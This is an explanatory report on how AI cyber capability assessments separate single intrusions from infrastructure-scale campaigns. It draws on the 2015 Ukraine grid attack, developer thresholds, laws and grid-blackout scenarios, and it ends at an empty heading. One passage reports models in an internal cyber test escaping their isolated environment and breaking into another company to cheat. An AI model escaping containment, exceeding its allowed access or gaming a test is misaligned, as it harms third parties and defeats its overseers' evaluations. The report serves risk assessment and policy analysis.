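# Single intrusions and infrastructure-scale campaigns as targets of AI cyber capability assessment

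## What separates an intrusion from a campaign against infrastructure

AI cyber capability assessment means finding out whether an AI model could help someone do serious harm through computer networks. The companies that build the most capable models do this work, as do government institutes and independent testers. What they need to find out depends on the scale of harm they are assessing, because breaking into one company and cutting off a region's electricity are different tasks.

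An *intrusion* means gaining unauthorised access to one organisation's systems and achieving an objective there, such as copying a customer database. A *campaign* is a sustained, organised series of intrusions and effects serving one purpose, often against several targets. *Infrastructure-scale harm* means disruption of essential services over a wide area or for a long time, or economic damage in the billions of dollars. A campaign can cause a power outage and still fall far short of infrastructure-scale harm.

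### Assessments, threat models and thresholds

*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) defines a *capability assessment* as gathering evidence on whether a model has abilities that could increase risks to public safety and security. The report is from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Most of the evidence comes from structured tests called evaluations. Experts then have to interpret the scores, because a high score on hacking puzzles does not by itself show that a model could help with an attack.

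A *threat model* is an explicit account of who attacks what, by which steps, and with what harm. A threat model for a blackout would name the attacker and the utilities, list the steps from the first email to the opened circuit breaker, and estimate how many people lose power and for how long. The Forum says threat modelling typically starts from the most severe outcomes. Developers can then look for the *bottleneck*, the step or resource that most limits an attacker and whose removal would therefore change the risk most. *Uplift* is how much a model improves on what a given attacker could do without it. A model that helps with a step that was already easy gives little uplift, even if its test results look impressive.

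Developers also set thresholds in advance. A *capability threshold* is a stated level of model ability at which a developer must assess further or add safeguards. An *outcome threshold* is defined by a harm the model would help cause, rather than by a skill. The Forum found that capability thresholds are more common in cybersecurity. It explains that skills are easier to measure than risks, and that outcome thresholds, though tied directly to real harm, need a realistic scenario that someone can define and test. The published wording varies considerably between companies.

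### The stages of an ordinary intrusion

Most intrusions follow a recognisable order, which the consultancy Booz Allen (2026) divides into seven stages. The attacker first gathers information about the target (reconnaissance), then gets an initial foothold, perhaps because an employee opens a malicious attachment. Next the attacker secures that foothold so that restarting one computer does not end the operation. With stolen passwords and other credentials, the attacker raises an ordinary user's rights to those of an administrator (gaining privileges) and moves from machine to machine across the network (lateral movement). The last stage is the objective, which Booz Allen says is typically control of the domain, the central system that manages who can log in to what. From there an attacker can copy, encrypt or delete nearly anything.

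*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) profiles a ransomware attack on a single company. A syndicate of about ten people, with resources of around $1 million, exploits a flaw in a public-facing web application to break into a company with annual revenue of $250 million to $1 billion. It copies the company's data, encrypts the originals and seeks a ransom of roughly $1 million. The syndicate doesn't need to know anything about how the company makes its products.

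### Information technology and operational technology

The gang in that profile deals only with *information technology* (IT), the systems that handle data. At a power company, these are the systems for billing, customer service, accounting and email, according to a petition to regulators from the advocacy group Resilient Societies. *Operational technology* (OT) consists of the computers and controllers that run physical processes such as power, water and manufacturing. The most familiar example is the control-room screen where a dispatcher sees the state of distant substations and can switch them on or off.

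Knake notes in *A Cyberattack on the U.S. Power Grid*, a memorandum for the Council on Foreign Relations, that a defender should in theory spot unusual activity in OT quickly, because a control system usually performs a single function and exchanges routine messages with a few other devices. In practice, many of these systems run on computing technology a generation old, were designed without security in mind, and cannot be updated.

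An attacker who targets IT often wants software to do something its makers never intended, while one who targets OT may need only the intended functions. Lee and Conway write in *Ten Years After Ukraine’s Power Grid Cyberattack* that opening circuit breakers through the management system "isn't a vulnerability—it's a feature." The difficult part is knowing which command to give, what the equipment will do in response and how the staff will try to undo it. Both men investigated the 2015 attack. Lee now heads Dragos, which sells OT security, so he has a commercial interest in the view that ordinary IT security falls short, but the Ukrainian record supports him on this point.

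### Ukraine, December 2015

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut the power at three regional electricity distributors in Ukraine, causing the first publicly acknowledged outage from a cyberattack. The fullest public account is *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, E-ISAC, and the security training institute SANS. CISA's alert *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* draws on American officials' interviews with staff at six Ukrainian organisations, and since 2021 it has attributed the operation to Russian state actors.

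The attack began with ordinary phishing. In the spring of 2015 the attackers emailed malicious Office documents to many Ukrainian organisations, including the three distributors. Staff who opened the documents and agreed to a prompt installed malware known as BlackEnergy 3. The attackers collected passwords, took over the business networks and then probably passed as authorised users. They reached the control networks through the companies' own remote-access connections, which seem to have required no second proof of identity. E-ISAC and SANS saw no exploit code in the incident. This should concern assessors, because nearly every developer treats the discovery of a *zero-day*, a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it, as a major warning sign.

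E-ISAC and SANS divide an attack on industrial controls into two stages, and everything up to this point belongs to Stage 1. Completing Stage 1 breaches the control system but causes no physical effect. Stage 2 covers developing, testing and carrying out the attack on the process itself, which required abilities that the data thieves in the earlier profile did not need.

One difference was process knowledge. The three distributors each used a different management system, and the attackers learned to operate all of them. They also wrote destructive firmware (a device's built-in software) for the units that carry commands from the control room to the substations. E-ISAC and SANS have high confidence that the attackers tested their tools beforehand, probably on their own equipment.

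That learning took time inside the networks. The attackers appear to have had access for more than six months before the outage, and press reports gave no sign that anyone at the companies was continually watching the control networks for intruders. *Active defence*, meaning people or software that notice an attacker during the attack and respond, was apparently missing from those networks, where it mattered most. E-ISAC and SANS noted that a long operation gives defenders many chances to catch it, but nobody took them in this case.

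Then the attackers had to act at several places almost at once. Company staff told the American team that the attacks began within 30 minutes of one another and that several people were operating the breakers remotely. Lee and Conway estimated that the effort took 20 people and 45 minutes. *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) described utility workers watching helplessly as substations went off. Around the same time, the attackers wiped workstations, corrupted the substation devices, arranged for backup power to fail and flooded at least one call centre with thousands of calls. None of these additional actions caused the blackout, but most of them served to slow the repair.

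E-ISAC and SANS ranked the attackers' ability to conduct long reconnaissance and then a synchronised attack on many sites above any of their tools or technical expertise. The judgement is persuasive, because the attackers opened the breakers themselves through the distributors' own controls, rather than with malware.

The same attackers struck again in December 2016, blacking out part of Kyiv, and by then they had built much of their expertise into software. According to Lee and Conway, work that had taken 20 people 45 minutes now took 45 seconds. The 2015 attack did require many people working together, but that requirement came from the attackers' tools as much as from the grid. An assessor who assumes coordination will always be an obstacle could be wrong.

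### How much damage it did

About 225,000 customers lost power for one to six hours, depending on the place. The number of substations affected is less certain. E-ISAC and SANS gave a minimum of 27 but also repeated one company's statement that it alone had lost 30, and Lee and Conway now say more than 50. Staff restored power by switching to manual operation, which they knew well from ordinary equipment failures. Full recovery took much longer, and Lee and Conway report that the utilities went without automated control for almost a year.

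This was a serious event for the three companies but a minor one for the country. E-ISAC and SANS rated the effect on the power system as low. About 73 megawatt-hours went undelivered, roughly 0.015 per cent of Ukraine's daily consumption.

Nobody seems to have estimated what the Ukrainian blackout cost. Johansmeyer (2025), in *Lights Out*, lists the economic loss as unavailable and expects it was small. The 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada allows a crude check. It affected 50 million people for at least 29 hours by Johansmeyer's account, and Knake puts its cost at $4 billion to $10 billion, or roughly $3 to $7 per person per hour. At that rate, a six-hour blackout affecting 230,000 people, the slightly higher figure Johansmeyer uses, would cost between $4 million and $10 million. Lower Ukrainian incomes would reduce this estimate, while ruined equipment and a year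 of manual work would raise it, but the total is very unlikely to reach $1 billion.

Johansmeyer concludes from cases like this that victims can usually reverse the damage from a cyberattack, and that blackouts from hacking have so far been trivial beside those from hurricanes. He is right about the record, but it is short and partly reflects local conditions. Knake reports that most experts think the American grid's complexity would make it hard to return to manual control, and that some newer equipment may not allow it at all. The same attack could therefore do far more damage elsewhere without requiring more skill from the attacker. Cardenas, whose team analysed the malware used against Ukraine's grid, told UC Santa Cruz (2024) that the attacks had caused only local blackouts, whereas a collapse of the whole grid would leave the country without power for several days.

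### Two dimensions of scale

"Large-scale cyberattack" can thus refer to the kind of operation or to the size of the loss. The kind of operation depends on how many organisations the attackers enter, whether they reach physical processes, how long they stay and how closely they must coordinate. The table compares the Ukrainian attack with the data theft profiled earlier.

| | Data theft and extortion at one company | Ukraine, December 2015 |
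|---|---|---|
| Kind of operation | One intrusion, IT only | Campaign across IT and OT; six organisations entered, three blacked out |
| People | About 10 | About 20 during the attack itself |
| Timing | No need to synchronise | Over six months of access, then three companies within 30 minutes |
| Size of loss | Ransom of about $1 million sought, plus the victim's own costs | No published figure; probably some millions of dollars |

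The two operations have little in common, but their losses may be within a factor of ten of each other. An operation can also cause large losses without switching off a power grid, as NotPetya did. Johansmeyer puts the damage from this destructive malware, which spread from Ukraine to other countries in 2017, at $10 billion. There is no precedent for a very demanding operation that also causes a very large loss. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* puts a $100 billion grid attack four orders of magnitude beyond any on record.

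Many small intrusions can also add up to large losses. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses an estimate of about $500 billion a year for cybercrime worldwide, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If a model raised that total by one per cent, the extra harm would be around $5 billion a year, and all of it might come from ordinary intrusions. The Frontier Model Forum lists as an open question how to weigh this cumulative uplift to many novices against uplift that lets one actor mount a huge attack.

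This is a problem for assessors because current tests mostly cover the skills needed for a single intrusion. The Forum lists the tested skills as reconnaissance, social engineering, writing malicious code, finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, using standard tools, and operating inside networks. In the Ukrainian case, tests of these skills would cover the months before the attackers touched the controls. They would show much less about the ability to learn three unfamiliar control systems or strike three companies in the same half hour. The network skills include staying hidden, but the Forum concedes that simulated networks may have no defenders to hide from. It is still unsettled which abilities an assessor must test when a threshold refers to disruption of infrastructure or very large damage, and when skill at a single intrusion is enough.

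## Reading what a threshold asks for

Whether skill at a single intrusion crosses a threshold depends on how the developer or legislature worded that threshold. Twelve AI developers have published policies on severe risks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Six of them belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which collected their cyber thresholds as of January 2026. The table paraphrases that collection. For Microsoft and OpenAI, which use several levels, it gives the level called High.

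| Developer | What the wording covers | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Helping a moderately skilled person find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation | One skill, short of an intrusion |
| Anthropic | Enhancing or automating sophisticated destructive attacks, for example through extensive, hard-to-detect intrusions | Intrusion or campaign; Anthropic has since removed it |
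| Google DeepMind | Uplift in high-impact attacks that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | Severe harm, with no figure |
| Meta | Automated compromise of a well-protected corporate environment; automated use of zero-days before defenders can patch them; widespread losses from fraud | One organisation; one skill; widespread economic damage |
| Microsoft | Helping someone of low to medium skill conduct "highly disruptive or destructive" attacks, including on critical infrastructure | One serious attack, with infrastructure as an example |
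| OpenAI | Automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | One intrusion, or one skill |

### One network, critical infrastructure or severe harm

Meta comes closest to describing a single intrusion. Its first cyber threshold describes an attack on one company's well-protected IT environment, with defenses such as up-to-date software and two-factor authentication. Meta does not specify what the attacker does after getting in. Its third threshold is quite different because it concerns large-scale fraud, which can cause widespread losses without anyone breaking into a network.

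Microsoft is the only one of the six to mention critical infrastructure in its threshold, but only as an example, so a destructive attack on a retailer could also count. Microsoft does not put a number on "highly disruptive" either. The Ukrainian attack of December 2015 would arguably qualify, although its cost was probably modest. Microsoft's top level, Critical, does not mention infrastructure. A model reaches it by helping a low-skilled person exploit major vulnerabilities, or by helping a well-resourced expert use novel strategies against hardened targets. Moving from High to Critical therefore requires a larger contribution from the model, but not necessarily greater harm.

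Google defines its threshold by the harm and doesn't specify the attack. The April update to its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) kept the January wording and still gives no figure for "severe". "Expected harm" normally means the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. If Google intends that sense, a model that added one percentage point to the chance of a $100 billion attack would add $1 billion of expected harm, as much as a model that made a $1 billion attack certain. An assessor would need very different evidence for those two cases.

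The April update did change the provisions around the threshold. Google now recommends stronger protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups stealing a model that reaches it. The update also introduced a lower class of threshold for harm that is significant but not severe. This class covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and some risks from AI research and misaligned models, but not cyber attacks. A local blackout of the kind seen in Ukraine may therefore fall below every cyber threshold in Google's framework.

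Anthropic has made the largest change. Its January wording, which referred to extensive intrusions that defenders struggle to detect, came close to describing a campaign. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, report that the company dropped its references to cyber operations in February 2026 without giving a reason. They suggest it may have come to think such attacks unlikely to be catastrophic, and note that cyber had only ever been under "active assessment" and was never a formal category.

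That guess fits the text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in which catastrophic risk means harms such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. A week-long regional power cut would be terrible but would fall short of that. Anthropic still publishes cyber test results for new models, however, and it covers cyber offence, in tiers, in a separate, less well-known compliance framework written for regulators.

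### OpenAI's definition of severe harm

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the largest figures of any of these documents. It counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. NotPetya caused $10 billion in damage and would have had to cause about twenty times as much to qualify. The $100 billion grid attack that GovAI considered would also fall short, even though it would be far beyond anything on record.

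The cyber capabilities in the same document are far more modest. A model reaches High if it can automate the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities. To reach Critical, it must, without human help, find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened, critical, real-world systems, or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a broad instruction. Neither level requires a demonstration that the model's attacks disrupt any system.

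OpenAI argues that these abilities could lead to severe harm. At High, it expects automation to increase the volume of existing attacks and perhaps upset the balance between attackers and defenders. At Critical, it fears that one actor could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems. OpenAI mentions industrial systems as a place where the harm might happen, and a model does not have to demonstrate that it can operate one to reach the threshold.

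OpenAI seems to have set the threshold this low on purpose. It tracks a category of risk only if it can find evaluations of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". A laboratory can test whether a model can break into a hardened system, but it can't stage a $200 billion attack to see whether a model helps. OpenAI also requires safeguards before it releases a High model and, for a Critical model, during development, so a threshold that required evidence of severe harm would be met too late. And since harm on this scale has never happened, nobody can infer from past incidents how capable a model must be to cause it.

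These are good reasons, but the approach has a drawback, which OpenAI's model Astra illustrates. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability. On 1 September, Astra became the first model OpenAI designated Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that Astra, if suitably equipped, can discover unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction. This is strong evidence that Astra can find and exploit flaws, but it does not establish that Astra could help someone keep a region without power for a week, and OpenAI's Critical level does not require that. A reader who sees "Critical" next to a definition stated in hundreds of billions of dollars could easily infer more than OpenAI has found.

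A test built around zero-days can also underestimate how much a model would help attackers. The Ukrainian attackers apparently used no exploit code when they opened the breakers. A similar group might get a great deal of help from a model that was mediocre at finding flaws but very good at explaining unfamiliar control systems.

### Capability thresholds and outcome thresholds

OpenAI's choice reflects a wider trade-off between what matters and what testers can measure. The Frontier Model Forum describes four kinds of threshold. The easiest to apply is a limit on the amount of computing used in training, but more computing does not always mean more danger. At the other extreme, a developer can set a limit on the risk itself, as a probability or a severity, but must then estimate future events, which nobody can do reliably. Capability and outcome thresholds lie between these two, and outcome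 thresholds also require a judgement about how much the model helps a given attacker.

The August version of METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) contains a capability threshold that testers could apply. It defines a tier for models that can carry out damaging cyberattacks by themselves, at no more than the cost of human experts. A model reaches the tier when it can solve, with 50 per cent reliability, offensive challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Testers can check this by collecting tasks, timing some experts on them and running the model on the same tasks. METR offers the tier only as an example and notes that developers may prefer others.

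The score's implications for infrastructure are much less clear. METR writes that such a model could enable significant damage to critical infrastructure, but the eight-hour tasks do not test that step. An expert's working day is a small part of an operation in which the attackers had access for more than six months. If an attack needed five such tasks in a row, a model with a 50 per cent chance at each would succeed about 3 per cent of the time (0.5⁵), assuming one independent attempt per task. Allowing retries would raise the figure a lot, unless failed attempts alerted the defenders. So even a precise score needs a threat model before it can support a claim about harm. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, made a similar point to a congressional subcommittee as head of the Frontier Model Forum, arguing that evaluations should follow realistic threat models and include activities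 such as persistence, meaning keeping access to a network over time.

Google handles the trade-off by using two thresholds. It keeps the main threshold at severe harm and sets an "alert threshold" somewhat below it, based on test results, expert assessments and other information. A model that reaches the alert threshold gets a closer analysis. This separates the harm from the evidence, which is clearer than OpenAI's approach. But without a figure for "severe", outsiders can't judge whether Google has set the alert threshold at the right level.

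An assessor cannot rely on the usual labels to identify the kind of threshold. The Frontier Model Forum classes Google's as a capability threshold, though it describes added harm and includes no skill that a tester could score. The Forum also classes all three of Meta's as outcome thresholds, though the one on zero-days describes an ability.

### The legal lines

Legislators have been more willing than most companies to set numerical thresholds for harm. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and, as Anthropic explains, requires frontier developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The financial threshold in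 OpenAI's definition of severe harm is at least a hundred times higher.

The rest of the Californian definition matters as much as the figures. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. An attack by a criminal who uses a model as an adviser at every step would therefore seem not to count, however large the damage. The definition also requires a "single incident", so many small intrusions that together raised worldwide cybercrime by one per cent, at a cost of perhaps $5 billion a year, would not count either. Much of the cost of a blackout is lost business, and lawyers could dispute whether that is damage to property.

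New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property. It also covered crimes that a model commits without meaningful human intervention. Governor Hochul signed the Act that December, after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to the Californian law.

An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, counted cyberattacks on critical infrastructure as a critical harm if they caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. This covered attacks conducted by a model and attacks by humans using a model's precise instructions. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Its successor, SB 53, doubled the dollar figure and dropped the infrastructure requirement.

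METR's adaptation of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers the risk of enabling "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical systems and infrastructure", but gives no figure.

### Five parts of a threshold

An assessor can compare these wordings by breaking each into five parts: the actor, the target, the effect, its size and how much the AI contributes. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, has a similar list for tests of dangerous capabilities. The list covers the harmful outcome, the actor and what that actor already has, and the bottleneck that the model weakens. CSIS also wants testers to record which human and physical obstacles remain and whether the same ability helps defenders.

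The next table applies the five parts to Google's vague wording and METR's precise wording. The last column shows an invented outcome threshold that specifies all five.

| Part | Google | METR | Invented outcome threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Not stated | The model itself | Ten criminals with no OT experience |
| Target | Not stated | Not stated | Electricity distributors |
| Effect | "High impact" attacks | "Damaging" attacks | Loss of power |
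| Size | "Severe", no figure | Not stated | One million customers for a week |
| AI contribution | "Sufficient uplift" over having no generative AI | Full automation, at no more than the cost of experts | Chance of success rises from under 1 in 100 to at least 1 in 10 |

Google specifies actors with low to medium resources for chemical and biological weapons but not for cyber, so the assessor has to choose the actor, and that choice may decide the result. A criminal gang gains more from a model than a state's hacking unit does, but the gang starts a long way from being able to black out a region, while the state unit may be missing only one or two steps. The Frontier Model Forum found that most developers have low-skilled attackers in mind and that their frameworks generally leave out highly skilled and well-resourced groups, though it concedes that these groups may be able to do the most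 harm. This is a serious omission for infrastructure, since American officials attribute the 2015 blackout to Russian state actors.

The actor can also be the model itself. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal cyber test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, for information that helped them cheat. Nobody had told them to attack the company. Thresholds worded in terms of help for novices do not cover such a case, but METR's tier and the Californian definition could.

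METR's wording specifies performance precisely but doesn't specify the target or the size of the harm. The invented wording specifies all three, but no laboratory could test it directly. An assessor would have to estimate the chance of success by testing separate steps and using a threat model to combine the results. The invented wording is still useful because two assessors who disagreed could identify the step they disagreed about.

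How much a model must contribute is the hardest part of a threshold to compare between companies. Amazon requires "material" uplift, Microsoft "meaningful" and Google "sufficient". Meta's thresholds depend on whether a model can "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). Read literally, this condition is strict, because a model would not meet it if another tool could do the same job.

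The baselines also differ, and over time this may matter more than the adjectives. Google compares a model with a world without generative AI, while Amazon compares it with other publicly available research and tools. If a company released a strong hacking model for anyone to download, an equally strong new model would then add almost nothing by Amazon's measure but as much as before by Google's. The same test score could therefore put a model over Google's threshold and under Amazon's.

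### Infrastructure disruption "or" very large damage

Developers and assessors often mention infrastructure and economic loss together. The Frontier Model Forum, for instance, describes cyber evaluations as evidence of whether a model could assist in targeting critical infrastructure "or cause widespread economic damage". A threshold worded this way contains two separate tests, because either result can occur without the other. The 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid disrupted infrastructure without causing very large economic losses, and a worm or a theft can cause over a billion dollars in losses without affecting infrastructure.

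The joining word determines what an assessor has to prove. With "or", evidence of either result is enough to put a model over the threshold, but clearing the model means ruling out both. The infrastructure clause of SB 1047 used "and". The attack had to hit critical infrastructure and also cause mass casualties or $500 million of damage, so an assessor needed evidence of both conditions to put a model over the threshold, but could clear it under that clause by ruling out one.

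Suppose tests show convincingly that a model knows almost nothing about OT, and suppose the attackers have no other source of that knowledge. This could nearly rule out the model meeting an "and" threshold, at least for attacks that work through the control systems. Under an "or" threshold, very large damage would still need to be assessed, since an attacker could cause it through ordinary IT. A model's skill at exploiting widely used software is important evidence about damage, but it is of little help in judging whether anyone could keep the power off.

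Each half of the threshold also needs its own minimum size. "Disruption of critical infrastructure" with no figure would cover a brief outage in one town. In Ukraine, 225,000 customers lost power for at most six hours, or no more than 1.35 million customer-hours. A million customers without power for a week would be 168 million customer-hours, more than 120 times as much. Two assessors could agree on the wording and still have attacks of such different sizes in mind. Before choosing any tests, they need to agree on how many people must lose service and for how long, and separately on how much financial loss counts as very large.

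## Working back from damage to the attack it requires

An assessor who has settled on a size of harm can work backwards from it. The damage in dollars implies a number of people without power for a number of days. That outage implies certain physical effects on the grid, and those effects imply a number of sites and an action at each one. The assessor can then list the abilities an attacker would need and ask which is scarcest.

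GovAI, a nonprofit that researches AI policy, has worked back from $100 billion in damage to the AI-enabled attack on the American grid needed to cause it. Matthew van der Merwe wrote the report, which appeared in July 2026 as one of GovAI's *Threat Modeling* studies. It is a good worked example because the arithmetic is simple enough to redo, and because two earlier analyses of a similar scenario reached different results.

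### From dollars to days without power

GovAI estimates that causing $100 billion of damage would require a blackout affecting around 100 million people for roughly a week, or about $143 per person per day. The American grid serves over 330 million people, according to CSIS's *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure*, so the attackers would have to cut power to nearly a third of them.

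GovAI's price of $143 per person-day is towards the top of the range estimated for the 2003 North American blackout. The blackout affected 50 million people and lasted 29 hours, which comes to about 60 million person-days. Knake, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, gives a range of $4 billion to $10 billion for its cost, or $66 to $166 per person-day. *Quantifying Improbability* (Lee, Moskowitz and Pinelis, 2018), a study for the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, cites an estimate of $7 billion, or $116 per person-day.

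The weak point in this check is the 29-hour figure, because people got their power back at very different times. Lee and colleagues write that most consumers had it back within 48 hours and everyone within a week. If the average outage was half of 29 hours, each person-day cost twice as much, and 100 million people would need to lose power for only about four days to reach $100 billion. Adjusting for inflation would shorten that further, since the $7 billion is in 2003 dollars.

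A bigger disagreement is over what counts as damage. In 2015 the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies published *Business Blackout*, a scenario in which hackers black out 15 states and Washington, D.C. The attack leaves 93 million people without power, according to Insurance Journal's summary of the same title. Lee and colleagues quote a cost of $60 billion to $200 billion from the Lloyd's report, but Fortune (2015) reported $243 billion for the mildest version and $1 trillion for a version in which the hackers take out twice as many generators.

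*Electric Grid Cyberattack*, a threat model Tomes wrote during a two-week research sprint in 2024, explains much of the difference. For the middle version of the scenario, Tomes separates $130 billion in direct losses to businesses and households from a total of $544 billion, which includes knock-on effects on the economy over five years. Tomes reads the scenario as three days of total outage followed by 18 days of 50 per cent outage. That equals 12 full days without power, or about 1.1 billion person-days if it applies to all 93 million people.

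| Basis for the cost | Cost per person-day | Days without power for 100 million people to reach $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 blackout, at $4 billion | $66 | 15 |
| 2003 blackout, at $7 billion | $116 | 9 |
| Lloyd's middle version, direct losses only | $116 | 9 |
| GovAI | $143 | 7 |
| 2003 blackout, at $10 billion | $166 | 6 |
| Lloyd's middle version, with five years of knock-on losses | $487 | 2 |

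The direct losses in the Lloyd's scenario match those of the 2003 blackout almost exactly, though this is partly coincidence. Including five years of knock-on losses roughly quadruples the cost of each day and cuts the required blackout to two days. A threshold of "$100 billion in damage" can therefore mean a two-day blackout or a nine-day one, depending on whether knock-on losses count, which most thresholds don't specify.

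At the same $143 per person-day, a $10 billion grid attack would require 70 million person-days, slightly more than the 2003 blackout. It would therefore be roughly a deliberate repeat of that blackout, and a $100 billion attack would be more than eleven times as disruptive as the blackout was.

### The distance from any attack on record

GovAI puts the $100 billion attack four orders of magnitude above any on record, or at about 10,000 times the disruption. In the 2015 Ukrainian attack, 225,000 customers lost power for a total of about 9,000 to 56,000 customer-days. Dividing 700 million by these figures gives a ratio of 12,000 to 75,000.

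A customer in these statistics is usually an account rather than a person, and a household account may cover several people. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) puts the number at over 200,000 people, which would leave the ratio roughly unchanged. If each account covered two or three people, the ratio would fall to between 5,000 and 30,000. Either way, the ratio is about four orders of magnitude.

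The record is less certain. Caracas lost power during an American military operation there, and President Trump hinted that American expertise was responsible. CyberScoop found that neither the Pentagon nor US Cyber Command had publicly confirmed that a cyberattack caused the outage, and that a widely cited report blaming a cyberattack relied on anonymous sources and offered no forensic evidence. If a cyberattack did cause it, and the city's three million people lost power for one day, the $100 billion scenario would be a little over 200 times the record, instead of 10,000 times.

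Even then, nobody would have shown that such an attack works on a grid as large as the American one. As of March 2026, the United States had avoided a large-scale breach of its grid (McDonnell, 2026, *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks*).

### What has to happen to the grid

Grids hold spare generating capacity, so losing one power station normally causes no blackout. In July 2026 a reported cyberattack shut down a British power facility for four days without affecting the wider supply, according to TrendAI's *UK Power Facility Cyberattack Shutdown*. The attack was serious by the standards of most sites but added nothing to the count of person-days.

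To black out a large region, attackers would need the failure to spread. Lee and colleagues explain that the generators in a large interconnected grid run in step, and that supply must equal demand at every moment. A sudden, large imbalance in one place therefore travels through the whole network. Protective devices disconnect equipment to save it from damage, which can deepen the imbalance and set off more disconnections, a process engineers call a cascading blackout. The 2003 blackout was a cascade that began with a local imbalance, without an attack.

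A cascade can cut off power to tens of millions of people, but the outage does not last, because protective devices leave most of the equipment intact. Tomes estimates that operators could restore an undamaged grid in about a day. Roughly 60 per cent of American generating capacity restarts quickly, and the slower steam plants need 18 to 24 hours. The attackers in GovAI's scenario must extend the outage from about a day to a week.

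GovAI analyses two ways of doing so. In one, the attackers physically damage critical equipment, and power stays off until someone repairs or replaces it. The attackers need engineers who understand that equipment and how it fails. Most of their work is over once the damage is done, because large generators and transformers are custom-built and, as Tomes notes, take months to manufacture.

In the other, the attackers set off a cascading blackout and then keep the grid from recovering. They need less expertise in breaking machines, but they need to know a lot about how operators restart a grid, and they have to stay active for the whole week while thousands of people look for them.

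Attackers may not be able to use the damage route at all. A US government test in 2007 destroyed a generator, but the testers had switched off all the protective equipment beforehand. Tomes reports that the security company Dragos doubts that attackers could repeat the result outside a controlled test.

### The dispute over the Lloyd's scenario

The Lloyd's scenario follows the damage route. Its attackers trigger the collapse by destroying 50 generators, about 10 per cent of the region's capacity. Tomes accepts that this might cause a cascade but not that it would keep the power off for days. With 90 per cent of the generators still intact, operators should be able to restore over 90 per cent of service within 24 hours.

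This objection nearly removes the scenario from the $100 billion class. One day without power for 93 million people costs about $13 billion at GovAI's price per person per day. If a tenth of them stayed without power for another 20 days, the total would be only $40 billion.

The Lloyd's report gives a partial answer, which is that utilities would hesitate to reconnect until they understood what had wrecked the generators. Tomes doubts such caution would last for weeks unless the attackers struck again. The 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline is some evidence for the Lloyd's view. The ransomware reached only the company's IT, but the company shut the pipeline down for six days because it couldn't tell how exposed its control systems were. Tomes is probably right about what the machines could do, but how long frightened operators would wait is much harder to predict and can't be settled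 by studying generators.

### How many sites

Tomes estimates that for a damage attack to last, the attackers would have to put 50 to 60 per cent of the region's generating capacity, or around 400 generators, out of action. The Lloyd's report counted 676 large generators at 261 power stations in the region, so 400 generators would mean roughly 150 stations. GovAI's range of dozens to hundreds of targets includes both Lloyd's figure and Tomes's.

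*Integrated Infrastructure* (2020), also from Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies, describes an attack on the British distribution network, which carries power the last stretch to homes and businesses. A well-resourced attacker cuts off between 9 million and 13 million customers. The damage is closer to $10 billion than to $100 billion unless the power stays off for weeks.

Lee and colleagues simulated the Lloyd's attack 500,000 times to estimate how likely it was to succeed. At each power station, the simulated attackers had to get into the control room, find generators open to attack and overcome the protective equipment. The study combined these three steps into one success rate per station. Some generators then survived at random, because even good malware can fail. The attackers succeeded if they destroyed 18,000 megawatts of capacity across no more than 50 generators.

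| Success rate at each station | Chance that the whole attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 7% |
| 20% | 60% |
| 40% | 98.5% |

Lee and colleagues took 10 per cent as the rate at each station that best matched the Lloyd's attackers, which supports the description in the Lloyd's report of the attack as improbable but not impossible. But doubling that rate raises the attack's chance of success more than eightfold. Nobody has good data on the true rate, and Lee and colleagues admit that the chance of success ranges from essentially zero to 100 per cent depending on the skill they assume. Tomes guesses that an attack on this scale has a 0.1 to 1 per cent chance of happening each year, but that figure has the same problem, and Tomes labels it subjective.

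### Why coordination might be the bottleneck

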